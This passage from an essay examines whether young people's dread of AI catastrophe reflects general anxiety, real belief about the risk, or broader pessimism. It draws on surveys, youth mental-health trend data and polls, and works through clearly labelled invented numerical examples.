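Jin and colleagues also used a Bayesian network, which adds arrows to the lines. One arrow ran from fatigue to the fear of falling behind, and another from poor concentration to the fear of humanlike AI. The students answered only once, in November 2025, so the arrows don't establish that depression makes students afraid of AI.

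A single survey can't show which of two measures influences the other, but a third measure sometimes helps. Suppose tired students are no more likely than others to have had a job application rejected, but both tired students and rejected students tend to fear falling behind. The fear is then probably a result of both tiredness and rejection, because if it had caused them, they would tend to occur together. The computer program looks for such patterns among all the answers and chooses the arrows that fit them best.

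This works only if the researchers have measured every important factor. They had no data on personality, so an anxious temperament might have caused both the tiredness and the fear. The method also doesn't allow the network's arrows to form loops, so it can't show a cycle in which fear keeps students awake and tiredness makes them more afraid.

Even the analysis itself gave only weak support for the directions of the arrows. The researchers drew 10,000 new samples from their data and repeated the analysis on each. The connection between fatigue and the fear of falling behind appeared in about 90 percent of the samples. But the arrow started from fatigue in only 55 percent, little better than chance, and the researchers accepted any direction that reached 51 percent. The arrow from concentration reached 63 percent. Jin and colleagues say that the arrows are not evidence of cause or of what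 came first. Neither arrow led directly to a statement about losing control of AI.

The German survey of adults aged 18 to 74 has the best figures on anxiety itself. AI anxiety had a correlation of 0.34 with GAD-7 scores and 0.32 with depression. Anxiety and depression had a correlation of 0.81 with each other, so we can learn a good deal about one from a study of the other. Anxious people therefore tend to be more uneasy about AI, but AI anxiety and GAD-7 scores share only about 12 percent of their variation.

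Hajek and colleagues compare this figure with earlier correlations between general anxiety and other fears, which were 0.31 for climate anxiety, 0.64 for fear of war and 0.76 for anxiety about the coronavirus pandemic. General anxiety therefore seems to explain less of people's unease about AI than it did of their anxiety about the pandemic. The comparison is rough, because each fear had its own questionnaire, and one that includes symptoms such as poor sleep will correlate more strongly with general anxiety.

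The survey gives no correlation for young adults alone. Those aged 18 to 29 had an average AI anxiety score of 70.1, almost the same as the whole sample, and people aged 60 and over had the highest average, at 72.6. About one in nine people invited took part. The researchers suspect that those who fear new technology are less likely to join an online panel, so the averages may be too low.

Studies that measure neuroticism suggest something similar, though about different parts of the subject. Earlier research described in *Attitudes towards AI* found that neurotic people felt more eeriness after meeting a humanlike robot. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, Chinese medical students who were more neurotic were slightly more concerned about privacy and data security.

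Stress and an unclear sense of identity also play some part. Li and colleagues surveyed 2,176 Chinese graduate students and found that those with a clearer sense of identity had less AI anxiety, partly because they felt less stressed. How well students tolerated uncertainty affected the strength of these links. The researchers treat AI anxiety as a form of general anxiety, which is reasonable for a student who feels lost and sees AI as one more thing to cope with.

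Some of these differences may be partly genetic. Tan and colleagues compared 162 pairs of identical and fraternal Chinese twins aged 25 to 35. Identical twins share almost all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so if identical twins are more alike in their attitudes, genes are probably part of the reason. They found that negative attitudes to AI were significantly heritable. Some of the same genetic influences affected both wariness of robots and a readiness to feel exploited, which is not quite the same as anxiety. Heritable attitudes can still be reasoned, since genes can also affect how much people read or how readily they trust authority.

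Students' career prospects may affect their fear of AI more than their temperament does. AL-Nasa'h and colleagues surveyed 820 engineering and IT students in Jordan, where unemployment was above 21 percent in early 2025. AI anxiety had a correlation of 0.68 with worry about their future careers, so the two share 46 percent of their variation, almost four times as much as AI anxiety shared with general anxiety in Germany. Some of this overlap is circular, because several statements in the AI questionnaire are about jobs. The students' scores also varied far less than I would expect from 820 people. The standard deviation was 0.32 on a seven-point scale, so most students were within a third of a point of the average. I therefore wouldn't put much weight on the exact correlation.

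Farooqi, Pu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 students at the University of Toronto for *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*. Most felt some stress about losing future jobs to AI, and they gave specific reasons, such as news of layoffs, fewer openings for junior developers and a lack of internships. International students had more to fear because they needed work to stay in Canada. One graduate student who already had a job related to AI was less anxious. The students' fears varied with their circumstances, as we would expect if the fears rested on beliefs about the job market. We don't know whether fear of extinction works the same way.

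### A survey of existential anxiety

One study seems to show that fear of AI catastrophe is almost universal. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* (Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia, about half of them in their twenties. It reported that 96 percent had a fear of death related to AI and 92.7 percent were anxious about meaninglessness.

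The researchers adapted an existing questionnaire about existential anxiety, which has 13 yes-or-no statements such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety." None of the original statements is about AI, so the researchers put the words "In terms of recent Artificial intelligence development" in front of each. It is hard to know what people meant when they agreed with the reworded statements. Some may have been thinking of being killed by AI, but others may have skipped the opening words and answered about death in general.

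Many people do seem to have skipped them. Of the 300 participants, 143 said they weren't aware of recent developments in AI such as ChatGPT. Their average score was 8.62 out of 13, almost the same as the 8.65 average among people who had tried ChatGPT. If the questionnaire measured anxiety about recent AI, people who were unaware of it should have scored lower.

The counting method also made the percentages larger. Each kind of anxiety had two or three statements, and one anxious answer seems to have been enough to count someone as having it. On emptiness, for example, 57 percent gave an anxious answer to one statement and 52 percent to the other, but the reported figure is 79 percent. The results are also slightly inconsistent. The average score is 9.6 when calculated from the answers to individual statements, but about 8.8 when calculated from the group averages.

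One result does suggest a connection with AI. People who strongly agreed that AI might soon take their job had an average score of 9.35, compared with 5.85 for the 26 who strongly disagreed. But the same gap would appear if the questionnaire measured ordinary existential anxiety and people with more of it also worried more about their jobs. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, especially as the researchers excluded anyone with a diagnosed mental-health disorder. They could have learned a lot by giving a random half of the participants the original statements, without the words about AI. If both halves had given the same answers, those answers would have had nothing to do with AI.

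### Separating anxiety from belief

To find out whether AI dread comes from anxiety or from a belief about the risk, researchers need to measure each person's dread, general anxiety and estimate of the probability of catastrophe. They can then calculate a *partial correlation*, which is the correlation between two measures with a third held constant. This would show, for example, whether anxious people feel more dread than calm people who give the same estimate.

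Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that dread has a correlation of 0.30 with anxiety and 0.40 with the estimated probability, and that anxiety and the estimate have a correlation of 0.20 with each other. The link between dread and anxiety, with the estimate held constant, is then

(0.30 − 0.40 × 0.20) / √((1 − 0.40²) × (1 − 0.20²)) = 0.22 / 0.898, or about 0.24.

The numerator subtracts the part of the link between anxiety and dread that could be due to anxious people giving higher estimates. The denominator adjusts the scale, because holding the estimate constant also removes some of the variation in dread and anxiety. The same calculation for dread and the estimate, with anxiety held constant, gives 0.34 / 0.935, or about 0.36. In this imaginary group, anxiety and belief would therefore each be linked to dread even with the other held constant. Together they would account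 for 21 percent of the variation in dread.

Other numbers would favour one side of the dispute. The rows below are all invented:

| Dread and anxiety | Dread and estimate | Anxiety and estimate | Dread and anxiety, estimate held constant | Dread and estimate, anxiety held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.39 |

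In the middle row, people with higher estimates have slightly more dread, but only because they are more anxious. In the bottom row, anxious people have slightly more dread, but only because they give higher estimates.

Nobody seems to have published this analysis for fear of AI catastrophe, among young people or anyone else. Rethink Priorities compared people's estimates of the chance of extinction with their worry about AI, but didn't measure general anxiety. The German survey measured anxiety but didn't ask how likely people thought extinction was.

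If an anxious temperament leads people to give higher estimates, as the experiments on mood suggest it might, holding the estimate constant would understate the effect of anxiety. In the first invented example, about 0.07 of the 0.30 link between anxiety and dread would come from anxious people giving higher estimates. If some students write "50 percent" without meaning it, their estimates would correlate poorly with everything else, which would make belief look less important than it is.

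Correlations like these also explain only why some people are more afraid than others. If the same piece of news made every student in a class much more afraid, the anxious ones might still be the most afraid, and the correlation with anxiety wouldn't change. Anxiety could then explain who was most afraid, but not why the whole class had become more afraid.

### Whether fear of AI makes people anxious

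Dread about AI may also make students more anxious in general. Many researchers in this field treat AI as a source of stress that leads to poor mental health. Jin and colleagues call this the mainstream view and offer the direction of the arrows in their own model as a reason to consider the reverse.

Studies that follow the same people over time can help show whether anxiety precedes fear of AI, but the existing ones are about dependence on AI. Jin and colleagues cite a study of adolescents by Huang and colleagues, which found that depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later depression. Liu, Gu and Shi (2026), in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students*, surveyed 1,451 students in three waves, starting in January 2026, to study how dependence relates to later anxiety. Relying on a chatbot is very different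 from fearing extinction, and a student who is afraid of AI may well avoid it. But these studies show that researchers can follow large numbers of young people to study how their mental health relates to AI.

Researchers could ask students every few months about their general anxiety, their dread of AI catastrophe and their estimate of the risk. If anxiety leads to dread, then among students with equal dread in September, the more anxious ones should show a larger increase in dread by spring. If dread leads to anxiety, then among students who were equally anxious in September, those with more dread should be more anxious by spring. Both patterns could appear if anxiety and dread increase each other.

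Researchers would also have to compare each student with her own usual levels of anxiety and fear of AI. Some people are always both more anxious and more afraid than others, and this alone can make one measure appear to predict the other. The evidence would be more convincing if a student's fear of AI increased after a period when she had been more anxious than usual.

Existing studies that have followed children since before 2022 might give an answer sooner. Very few ten-year-olds were worrying about extinction from AI in 2016, so their anxiety at that age can't have resulted from it. If the anxious children have more AI dread at twenty, their temperament or something else already present in childhood must have contributed. The researchers would have to ask these young adults about extinction directly instead of using the usual AI anxiety questionnaire.

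## Whether the generation's mental-health trends match the rise in AI worry

American college students were at their most anxious and depressed in 2022, when 29 percent of adults under 30 told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. By 2026 that share had almost doubled, to 55 percent, while students' mental health had improved four years in a row. If fear of AI were mainly an expression of general anxiety, the two should have risen and fallen together.

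The comparison is indirect because Pew asks about AI in daily life. No survey seems to have tracked young people's fear of AI catastrophe from year to year.

### Young people's distress since 2010

The longest American record for teenagers is the Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs every two years among a representative sample of high school students. In autumn 2021, 42 percent of them said they had felt persistently sad or hopeless during the past year. According to Education Week (2023), that share was 50 percent higher than in 2011 and 13.5 percent higher than in 2019, which implies earlier rates of about 28 and 37 percent. Roughly two-thirds of the rise since 2011 came before the pandemic.

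The share then fell to 40 percent in 2023, according to JED's *New CDC Report Offers Glimpse at Trends in Youth Mental Health* (2024). Kathleen Ethier, who directed the CDC's work on adolescent health, called that year's improvements "small yet significant" (Connecticut Public, 2024). CDC's *Youth Health in Focus* (2026) shows that the share had fallen significantly again by 2025 and that fewer students had seriously considered or attempted suicide. Sadness and hopelessness were still more common than in 2015.

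Critics of the 2025 report say the CDC left out key data, according to *CDC Teen Depression Report Shows Drops. Key Data Is Missing* (Wise, 2026). But two states that published their own results from the survey also saw large falls. In New Hampshire, persistent sadness or hopelessness fell from 44.2 percent in 2021 to 34 percent in 2025, according to *NH DHHS Releases 2025 Youth Risk Behavior Survey Results*. The Vermont Department of Health reports a fall from 29 to 23 percent between 2023 and 2025. It also reports a fall in anxiety, which is more relevant here than sadness. The share of students who felt nervous, anxious or on edge went from 36 to 29 percent.

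The US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which also covers younger teenagers, shows a similar turning point. The share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had had a major depressive episode in the past year fell from about 21 percent in the 2021 survey to about 15 percent in the 2024 survey.

The best data series on college students is the Healthy Minds Study, which measures symptoms with standard questionnaires. In 2021 its researchers reported that depression and anxiety had doubled since 2010, according to LearningWell's *A Promising Trend*. The newest round surveyed 67,477 students at 107 colleges, most of them aged 18 to 25. Whitford (2026), in *Student Mental Health Improving, but Slowly*, reports that 30 percent had moderate or severe symptoms of anxiety and 34 percent had symptoms of depression. In 2022 the figures were 37 percent for anxiety and, according to Human Progress'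 *College Students Report Less Depression, Anxiety, and Suicidal Thoughts*, 44 percent for depression. Students also reported less stigma around mental health in the latest round, which should have made them more willing to admit to symptoms, so underreporting probably doesn't explain the fall.

One recent survey seems to contradict all this. Oakdale Leader's *College students, young adults face mental health challenges* (2026) reports that nearly 70 percent of those surveyed for the insurer UnitedHealthcare had experienced concerns such as stress, anxiety or depression, the highest level in four years. YouGov, which ran the survey, also counted attention deficit disorder as a concern, according to SCHEV, Virginia's higher-education council. A student who had a stressful term could report a concern without having the symptoms that Healthy Minds measures. People may also use mental-health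 terms more freely than they did four years ago. The Healthy Minds figures are a better measure of anxiety, though the colleges it surveys change from year to year, so a small difference between two rounds may not reflect a real change in students' anxiety.

There is less sign of a recovery in Britain. In England, NHS surveys found that the share of 17- to 19-year-olds with a probable mental disorder rose from about one in ten in 2017 to about one in four in 2022, then changed little in 2023. More recent figures come from the Youth Voice Census, a survey of over 11,500 people aged 11 to 30. BACP (2026), the counsellors' association that helped to sponsor it, reports that the share with high anxiety was unchanged at 22 percent, while the share with high life satisfaction fell from 36 to 33 percent in a year. The share who named the economy as a national concern rose from 38 to 46 percent.

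### The two timelines

The table sets the American figures beside Pew's, in percentages. The years for college students are those in which the academic year ended.

| Year | High school students persistently sad or hopeless | College students with anxiety symptoms | College students with depression symptoms | Adults under 30 more concerned than excited about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | about 28 | – | – | – |
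| 2013 | 30 | – | – | – |
| 2016 | – | 21 | about 25 | – |
| 2019 | about 37 | – | – | – |
| 2021 | 42 | – | – | 31 |
| 2022 | – | 37 | 44 | 29 |
| 2023 | 40 | – | – | 42 |
| 2025 | lower than in 2023 | 32 | 37 | 47 |
| 2026 | – | 30 | 34 | 55 |

Most of the increase in distress came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so fear of today's AI can't have started it. Any teenagers who worried about superintelligence in 2015 were far too few to affect a national average.

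Distress then fell while concern about AI rose, so growing anxiety can't explain the growing concern. Older people's concern also jumped in 2023. A cause that affected everyone, such as the arrival of ChatGPT and the news about it, explains that jump better than teenagers' mental health does. The faster growth among the under-30s since 2024 suggests that another cause affects the young in particular, and the job market is an obvious candidate.

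Anxiety might also take years to turn into fear of AI. A student who was 15 when distress peaked in 2021 is 20 now and may still be prone to anxious thinking. But many of the students in the latest Healthy Minds round belong to that group, and they report less anxiety than students did in 2022, so any lasting effect from 2021 isn't showing up as symptoms.

Worry about AI may still be harmful. Some of the fall in distress since 2021 must be recovery from the pandemic, and that recovery could hide a smaller increase from another cause. Perhaps the student anxiety rate would be 27 percent instead of 30 if nobody had heard of AI. To find out, researchers would need to know what the anxious students were anxious about.

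### Less tolerance for uncertainty

Students' symptoms have eased, but they may have become steadily less able to tolerate uncertainty over thirty years. In a November 2026 paper in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Jeroen van Baar and colleagues combined 137 studies of intolerance of uncertainty, the trait that may make even a 1 percent risk hard to bear. The studies covered 37,298 undergraduates, with an average age of 20, in the United States and Canada between 1992 and 2023.

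The students' average score rose by 20.4 points over the period, on a scale from 27 to 135, according to Psychiatric News' *College Undergraduates Have Less Tolerance for Uncertainty* (2026). It rose three times as fast from 2012 onwards as before. These figures imply increases of roughly 0.4 points a year before 2012 and a little over 1 point a year afterwards.

In *How uncertainty-tolerant are you?*, a post about an earlier version of the study, van Baar puts the rise at one standard deviation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student at the end of the period would have been less tolerant of uncertainty than about 84 percent of students at the beginning. Van Baar knows of no other personality trait whose average has moved so far in a few decades, and suggests that intolerance of uncertainty may not be a fixed trait.

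This trend is the best evidence that young people might take news about AI harder than earlier generations would have. It can't be a result of that news, because it was under way long before there was any. But the data end in 2023, so they don't show whether tolerance continued to fall while symptoms of anxiety eased. The studies also tested different undergraduates each time, 70 percent of them women. Van Baar found the same trend after adjusting for changes in age and sex, but the rise in scores could still come from something particular to college life.

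The cause is unknown. Greenwood (2026), in *People Are Getting Worse at Handling Uncertainty*, quotes van Baar as saying that some researchers see 2012 as a turning point because mobile phones became widespread among young people around then. Van Baar conjectures that smartphones made people less able to tolerate uncertainty, which then made them anxious. Another popular explanation for the rise in anxiety is that people have become more aware of mental illness and report it more. The new study is evidence against this being the full explanation, because its questionnaire doesn't ask about symptoms. One statement, for example, is about always wanting to know what the future holds.

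A reader of van Baar's post asked whether young people have become less tolerant of uncertainty or are just exposed to more of it. The difference matters for fear of AI because a student who can't tell whether her profession will exist in five years has a practical reason to agree that she wants to know what the future has in store. If many students agree with the statement for reasons like hers, their scores partly reflect their circumstances, and a high score is weaker evidence that their temperament is the problem.

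### How much a more anxious generation could add

Anxious students may become afraid more easily than calm ones when they hear the same news about AI. If so, a generation with more anxious people would have more AI dread, even though anxiety didn't start the fear.

If 21 percent of students have anxiety symptoms, as in 2015–16, and a year of alarming headlines causes AI dread in 15 percent of them and 5 percent of other students, then about 7.1 percent of all students would feel that dread (0.21 × 15 + 0.79 × 5). With today's 30 percent, the same headlines would cause dread in 8 percent of students, about one-eighth more.

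Even if anxious students were ten times as easily frightened as calm ones, and half of the anxious students developed dread, the total would rise only moderately, from 14.5 percent to 18.5 percent, or a little over a quarter. By the same reasoning, the same headlines should have frightened fewer students in 2026 than in 2022, because fewer students are anxious now. The increase in concern since 2022 must come from the news, from AI itself, or from something else that changed.

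The percentages of frightened students are invented, and the calculation treats students as either anxious or calm. Intolerance of uncertainty may instead be a matter of degree. If almost everyone in a generation became somewhat less tolerant of uncertainty, calm students would react more strongly too, and the effect could be larger than calculated here.

### Why national trends can't show who is afraid

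Healthy Minds and Pew both have figures for 2022, 2025 and 2026. Across those three years, the correlation between student anxiety and young adults' concern about AI is almost exactly -1. This does not show that worrying about AI makes students less anxious. Student anxiety fell steadily while concern about AI rose steadily, and any two such trends will correlate almost perfectly. Student anxiety has nearly the same correlation with the calendar year.

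National percentages can't show whether anxious students are the ones who fear AI, because they give the size of each group but not the overlap. If distress and concern about AI had both risen since 2022, many people would have mistaken that for proof that the same students felt both.

Suppose two colleges each have 1,000 students, of whom 300 are anxious and 100 have AI dread. At the first, 75 of the students with dread are anxious and 25 are calm, so dread is seven times as common among anxious students. At the second, 30 of the students with dread are anxious and 70 are calm, so dread is equally common in both groups. A survey that published only the total numbers of anxious students and students with dread would give identical results for the two colleges, though temperament clearly matters only at the first.

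The falling national figures are therefore compatible with the German survey in which more anxious adults were more uneasy about AI.

Breaking the trends down by group would be a better, though still imperfect, test. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Study Finds Depression, Suicidal Ideation Among College Students Increased* (2026) describes an analysis of Healthy Minds data from 2007 to 2022, which SCHEV says covered more than 560,000 students. Symptoms of depression rose most steeply among women, students from racial minorities and students short of money. If distress makes people more afraid of AI, that fear should also have grown most in these three groups. Researchers would have to interpret the third group's results carefully, because those students also have the most to lose if AI takes the jobs they are training for.

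### Chatbot use and poor mental health

Chatbot use could confound the comparison between anxious and calm students. In *Kids Hooked on AI Chatbots Are Showing Dramatically Worse Mental Health*, Landymore (2026) reports that using chatbots for schoolwork and emotional support is linked to poor mental health and suicidal thoughts. The article draws on a 2026 survey by the JED Foundation, a mental-health advocacy group. Of the 9- to 17-year-olds surveyed, 90 percent had used a chatbot. Fifty-eight percent used one for schoolwork, 57 percent when they felt sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed, and 12 percent for friendship or companionship.

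Unhappy children have more reason to use chatbots, so some may have been unhappy before the chatbot use that the headline presents as the cause. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas whom Landymore quotes, was so scared of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" His fear came before the conversation, although asking repeatedly may have prolonged it.

The national trends don't suggest that chatbots have done great harm to the average teenager. Chatbot use went from almost nothing to nearly universal within a few years, and high school students' mental health improved between 2023 and 2025. Chatbots could still be harming a minority of heavy users without much effect on the average. Whitford reports that 7 percent of college students, who are older, use chatbots for counselling or emotional support. The figure for using one when stressed is 57 percent, probably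 higher partly because that description is broader.

Chatbot use is a possible *confounder* in research on AI dread because it could increase both general distress and fear of AI, making the two seem directly connected. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot until two in the morning may become more distressed because she sleeps badly, and more afraid of AI because she sees how capable it is. In a survey, she would look like someone whose anxiety had made her afraid of AI, even though her chatbot use had caused both.

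Heavy use of AI could equally hide a real connection between anxiety and fear of AI. The under-22s in The Up and Up's survey use AI more than older members of Gen Z and are less anxious about it. If distressed teenagers use chatbots the most, and familiarity makes AI less frightening, anxious teenagers might appear no more afraid of AI than calm ones even though anxiety raises their fear.

Researchers can partly address this by comparing anxious and calm teenagers who use chatbots about equally often. They would also need to ask what the teenagers use chatbots for, since an hour of help with algebra is unlikely to have the same effect as an hour of seeking reassurance.

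## Whether fear of AI is part of a wider pessimism

Owen and Mina are two invented students, both twenty. Owen expects most of what his parents took for granted to collapse within his lifetime. He thinks the climate will get much worse, he doesn't expect a pension, and he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40 percent. Yet he says all this cheerfully and sleeps well. Mina lies awake before every seminar and rang the doctor twice last month about a mole. But she thinks medicine will keep improving, governments will manage, and AI will do more good than harm.

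Pessimism can explain why someone gives a high estimate of the risk from AI, but not why the estimate upsets them. Mina might score 13 on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, while Owen, the pessimist, scores 2. In a poll on whether AI could destroy humanity, Owen would look like the more frightened of the two, but he doesn't have AI dread because he isn't distressed.

Young Americans have become more pessimistic while students have become less anxious. Selker (2026) reports in *Just 13% of youth feel America is headed in the right direction* that 55 percent of people aged 18 to 29 felt hopeful about the nation's future in 2021, and one in four did in spring 2026. Concern about AI rose over the same years, so it matches the trend in pessimism better than the trend in anxiety.

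### Gloom about much besides AI

Selker's figures come from the Harvard Youth Poll, which covers Americans aged 18 to 29. The November 2025 edition surveyed 2,040 people (Harvard Institute of Politics, *Harvard Youth Poll*, 2025). Thirteen percent thought the country was heading in the right direction, 30 percent expected to be better off than their parents, and 64 percent said American democracy was in trouble or had already failed. Only 35 percent agreed that Americans with different political views still wanted what was best for the country.

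Peck and Talev report in *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (2026) that by autumn 2026 the share of young Americans who saw the country heading in the right direction had dropped to 9 percent, the lowest in the poll's history. Sixty-nine percent were more fearful than hopeful about America's future. While 27 percent expected to be worse off than their parents, 25 percent expected to be better off, a difference within the margin of error. Five years earlier, 17 percent had expected to be worse off and 39 percent better off.

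AI is part of this gloom but not the main part. In the same poll, 64 percent said AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security, and 68 percent said this of the power of large corporations, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). Peck and Talev give 79 percent for the cost of living. The AI questions in the 2025 edition were about work and trust in chatbots, so a young person could answer all of them pessimistically without having thought about extinction.

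Harvard doesn't survey older adults, so its poll can't show that the young are unusually pessimistic. Axios' *Gen Z loses faith in America* points out that uncertainty about one's future is normal for young adults. People in their twenties were also uncertain in 2009, during the Great Recession, but only 37 percent said the country was on the wrong track, compared with 57 percent in November 2025.

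General gloom and concern about AI don't track each other closely from year to year. The wrong-track share was 58 percent in spring 2024, 51 percent that autumn and 57 percent in autumn 2025. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 39 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025. Young adults were about as gloomy in late 2025 as in spring 2024, but more of them were concerned about AI.

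Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the polling firm Generation Lab, argued more bluntly than other pollsters that young people are pessimistic in general. His firm surveyed 1,075 Americans aged 18 to 34 for Axios in the summer of 2026. Two-thirds disapproved of President Trump's performance, and 48 percent rated the economy as poor. Asked which party they trusted more to bring down the cost of living, respondents most often said neither. "They're kind of thumbs-down on everything," Beschloss told Talev (2026), in *Youth poll*. He added that AI was a big disruptor and that it was "easy to point to one faceless thing as the cause."

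That second remark suggests that young people have real troubles, can't tell where they come from, and blame AI. Talev gives some support for this, since 27 percent believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, which is more than research on job losses would suggest. However, only 3 percent said it had happened to them, and 24 percent said they knew someone. If 3 percent is right, a person who knows nine others well has a 24 percent chance of knowing at least one who lost a job this way (1 − 0.97⁹). The 24 percent figure therefore needn't be an exaggeration, although some of the 3 percent may be wrong about why they lost their jobs.

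In the poll, 71 percent also said they were at least as comfortable with AI as they had been a year earlier, which is hard to reconcile with "thumbs-down on everything". Some of them may have been equally uncomfortable both times, but at most 29 percent had become less comfortable. A person can also be comfortable using a chatbot and still expect AI to end badly, as Owen does.

Young people make distinctions on other subjects too. In the Harvard Institute of Politics' *Survey of Young Americans' Attitudes toward Politics and Public Service* (2025), 79 percent trusted their own doctor's advice about vaccines and 76 percent trusted scientists, but only 14 percent trusted the influencers or podcasters they listened to. Just over half trusted AI to help with assignments, but 18 percent trusted it for mental health support. People who disliked everything would have given more uniform answers.

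### Believing that the world will end

Expecting the apocalypse is a stronger form of pessimism than expecting to be poorer than one's parents. Billet, White and colleagues (2026) studied it in *End of world beliefs are common, diverse*. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, then gave it to 1,409 American adults in the main study: Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main study's data, which made it harder to adjust the analysis to suit the results.

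Felton (2026) reports in *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* that 28.9 percent of people in the main study agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. Matthew Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that by the end of the world, some people mean human extinction, some mean the collapse or transformation of civilisation, and others mean the destruction of the planet.

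The questionnaire measures five dimensions of belief:

- **Closeness:** how soon the end will come.
- **Human causation:** whether people will bring it about.
- **Divine causation:** whether God or another supernatural force will.
- **Personal control:** how much influence the person has over what happens.
- **Emotional valence:** whether the end will ultimately be good or bad.

Owen and an evangelical who expects the Second Coming might both say that the world will end in their lifetime. Owen would score high on human causation and low on divine causation, while the evangelical might score the reverse and welcome the end.

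Billet and colleagues then randomly assigned each participant one of five kinds of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. Participants rated how severe the risk was and how much of it they would tolerate. They also said whether they would support extreme measures against it, namely spending 10 percent of the country's GDP, imposing martial law or overthrowing the government.

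UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now* found that people who thought the end of the world was near, and that humans would cause it, saw greater risk and were more willing to support extreme measures. Those who expected God to bring about the end were less willing to support such measures. People who felt they had some personal control were more open to drastic government action. So were those who thought the end would be a good thing, which puzzled the researchers because people don't usually make great sacrifices to prevent something they welcome.

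*Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (StudyFinds, 2026) reports that the five dimensions together accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the danger was. An anxious temperament doesn't explain this link. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that beliefs about the end of the world still predicted how people responded to the risks after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, conservatism, conspiratorial thinking and religious fundamentalism.

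This is the strongest support for the idea that a general outlook affects how people judge particular dangers. The researchers assigned the dangers at random, so people couldn't pick the one that already frightened them. Someone who expected climate change to end the world might have had to rate supply-chain collapse. But judgments about particular dangers could also shape the general outlook, since a person who has concluded that war, AI and climate change are all severe threats has good reason to think the end may be near. StudyFinds also reports that the researchers found beliefs about the end of the world to be distinct from general pessimism, fatalism and anxiety about death, so the study is not direct evidence about general pessimism.

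#### Age and technological risk

Younger people were more likely to hold these beliefs, except among evangelical Protestants, whose beliefs were about as strong at any age, and Muslims, whose beliefs seemed to be stronger among older people. The average participant was 50, so most were not young.

Part of the age difference arises because "in my lifetime" is a longer period for the young. Suppose two people both think there is a 0.5 percent chance each year that the world will end. A 20-year-old who expects to live another 60 years should put the chance of seeing it at 26 percent (1 − 0.995⁶⁰). A 70-year-old who expects another 15 years should put it at 7 percent. They are equally pessimistic, but the younger one is much more likely to call the end of the world a real prospect in their lifetime.

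Billet told DW that people who expect the world to end in their lifetime tend to see AI, climate change and pandemics as more severe risks. We would expect this if fear of AI were part of a wider pessimism. But only about a fifth of the sample, some 280 people of all ages, rated technological risk. That category included disinformation as well as AI, so some of those who called it severe may have been thinking of disinformation.

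### Whether AI stands out

If young people's fear of AI were just part of a general gloom, AI wouldn't stand out much from the other things they fear. YouGov's August 2025 poll, in which American adults picked up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction, gives results by age. These are percentages:

| Cause | 18–29 | 30–44 | 45–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 61 | 54 | 50 | 56 |
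| Climate change | 49 | 40 | 25 | 26 |
| Robots or AI | 21 | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| A pandemic | 20 | 29 | 24 | 31 |
| An asteroid | 13 | 23 | 25 | 24 |
| A volcano or tsunami | 13 | 15 | 14 | 19 |
| A religious apocalypse | 9 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| A zombie apocalypse | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Under-30s picked AI as often as a pandemic, and far less often than nuclear war or climate change. They were about twice as likely as over-65s to pick AI, but the age gap for climate change was larger, at 23 percentage points.

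Under-30s picked an average of 2.1 causes each, about the same as the 2.0 picked by over-65s. The younger group chose more human-made dangers and fewer natural ones, which is closer to the view of most people who study extinction. That looks more like judgment than general pessimism. However, respondents could pick at most three causes, so anyone who feared everything would not stand out, and some answers, such as zombies, may not be serious.

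American voters' fears about AI seem to group together. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared how voters and AI experts judged 18 ways in which AI might harm society. Voters who thought a catastrophe likely also tended to expect geopolitical harm and a financial meltdown, with correlations above 0.5. The experts' answers didn't show these links. Voters may have had one overall opinion of AI that influenced all their answers. But they may also have thought that AI would cause a catastrophe by causing a war, in which case it makes sense to expect both or neither. These were all fears about AI, so the results don't show whether people who fear AI also fear climate change.

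The evidence on how minors' worries group together doesn't include AI. *Current global crises and youth mental health in Germany* reports repeated surveys of children and adolescents, whose worries about current crises increased between 2022 and 2024. Over the next year, worries about the pandemic, the economy, the climate, terrorism, migration and divisions in society all fell slightly, while worry about war stayed at 70 percent. The six declines are consistent with a generally brighter outlook. Worry about war presumably held steady because the children knew that wars were still going on.

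Some students seem to see danger everywhere. *Envisioning the Future in Times of Global Uncertainty* grouped university students by how threatening they found several social problems. Those in the "High Threat" group were the least satisfied with their lives, had the least sense of meaning in life and trusted institutions least. These students resemble Owen less than Leila, who is gloomy about the climate and her generation's prospects and also sleeps badly. If researchers studied only students like these, they would find it very hard to tell pessimism from distress.

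### The argument from pessimism

The case for explaining AI dread by pessimism can be set out in four steps:

1. Many young people expect the future to be worse in most of the ways that matter to them.
2. People with a bleak outlook judge each new danger mainly by that outlook, and pay little attention to the evidence about it.
3. So when they hear that AI might destroy humanity, they readily believe it.
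4. Believing this distresses them, often enough and badly enough to count as dread.

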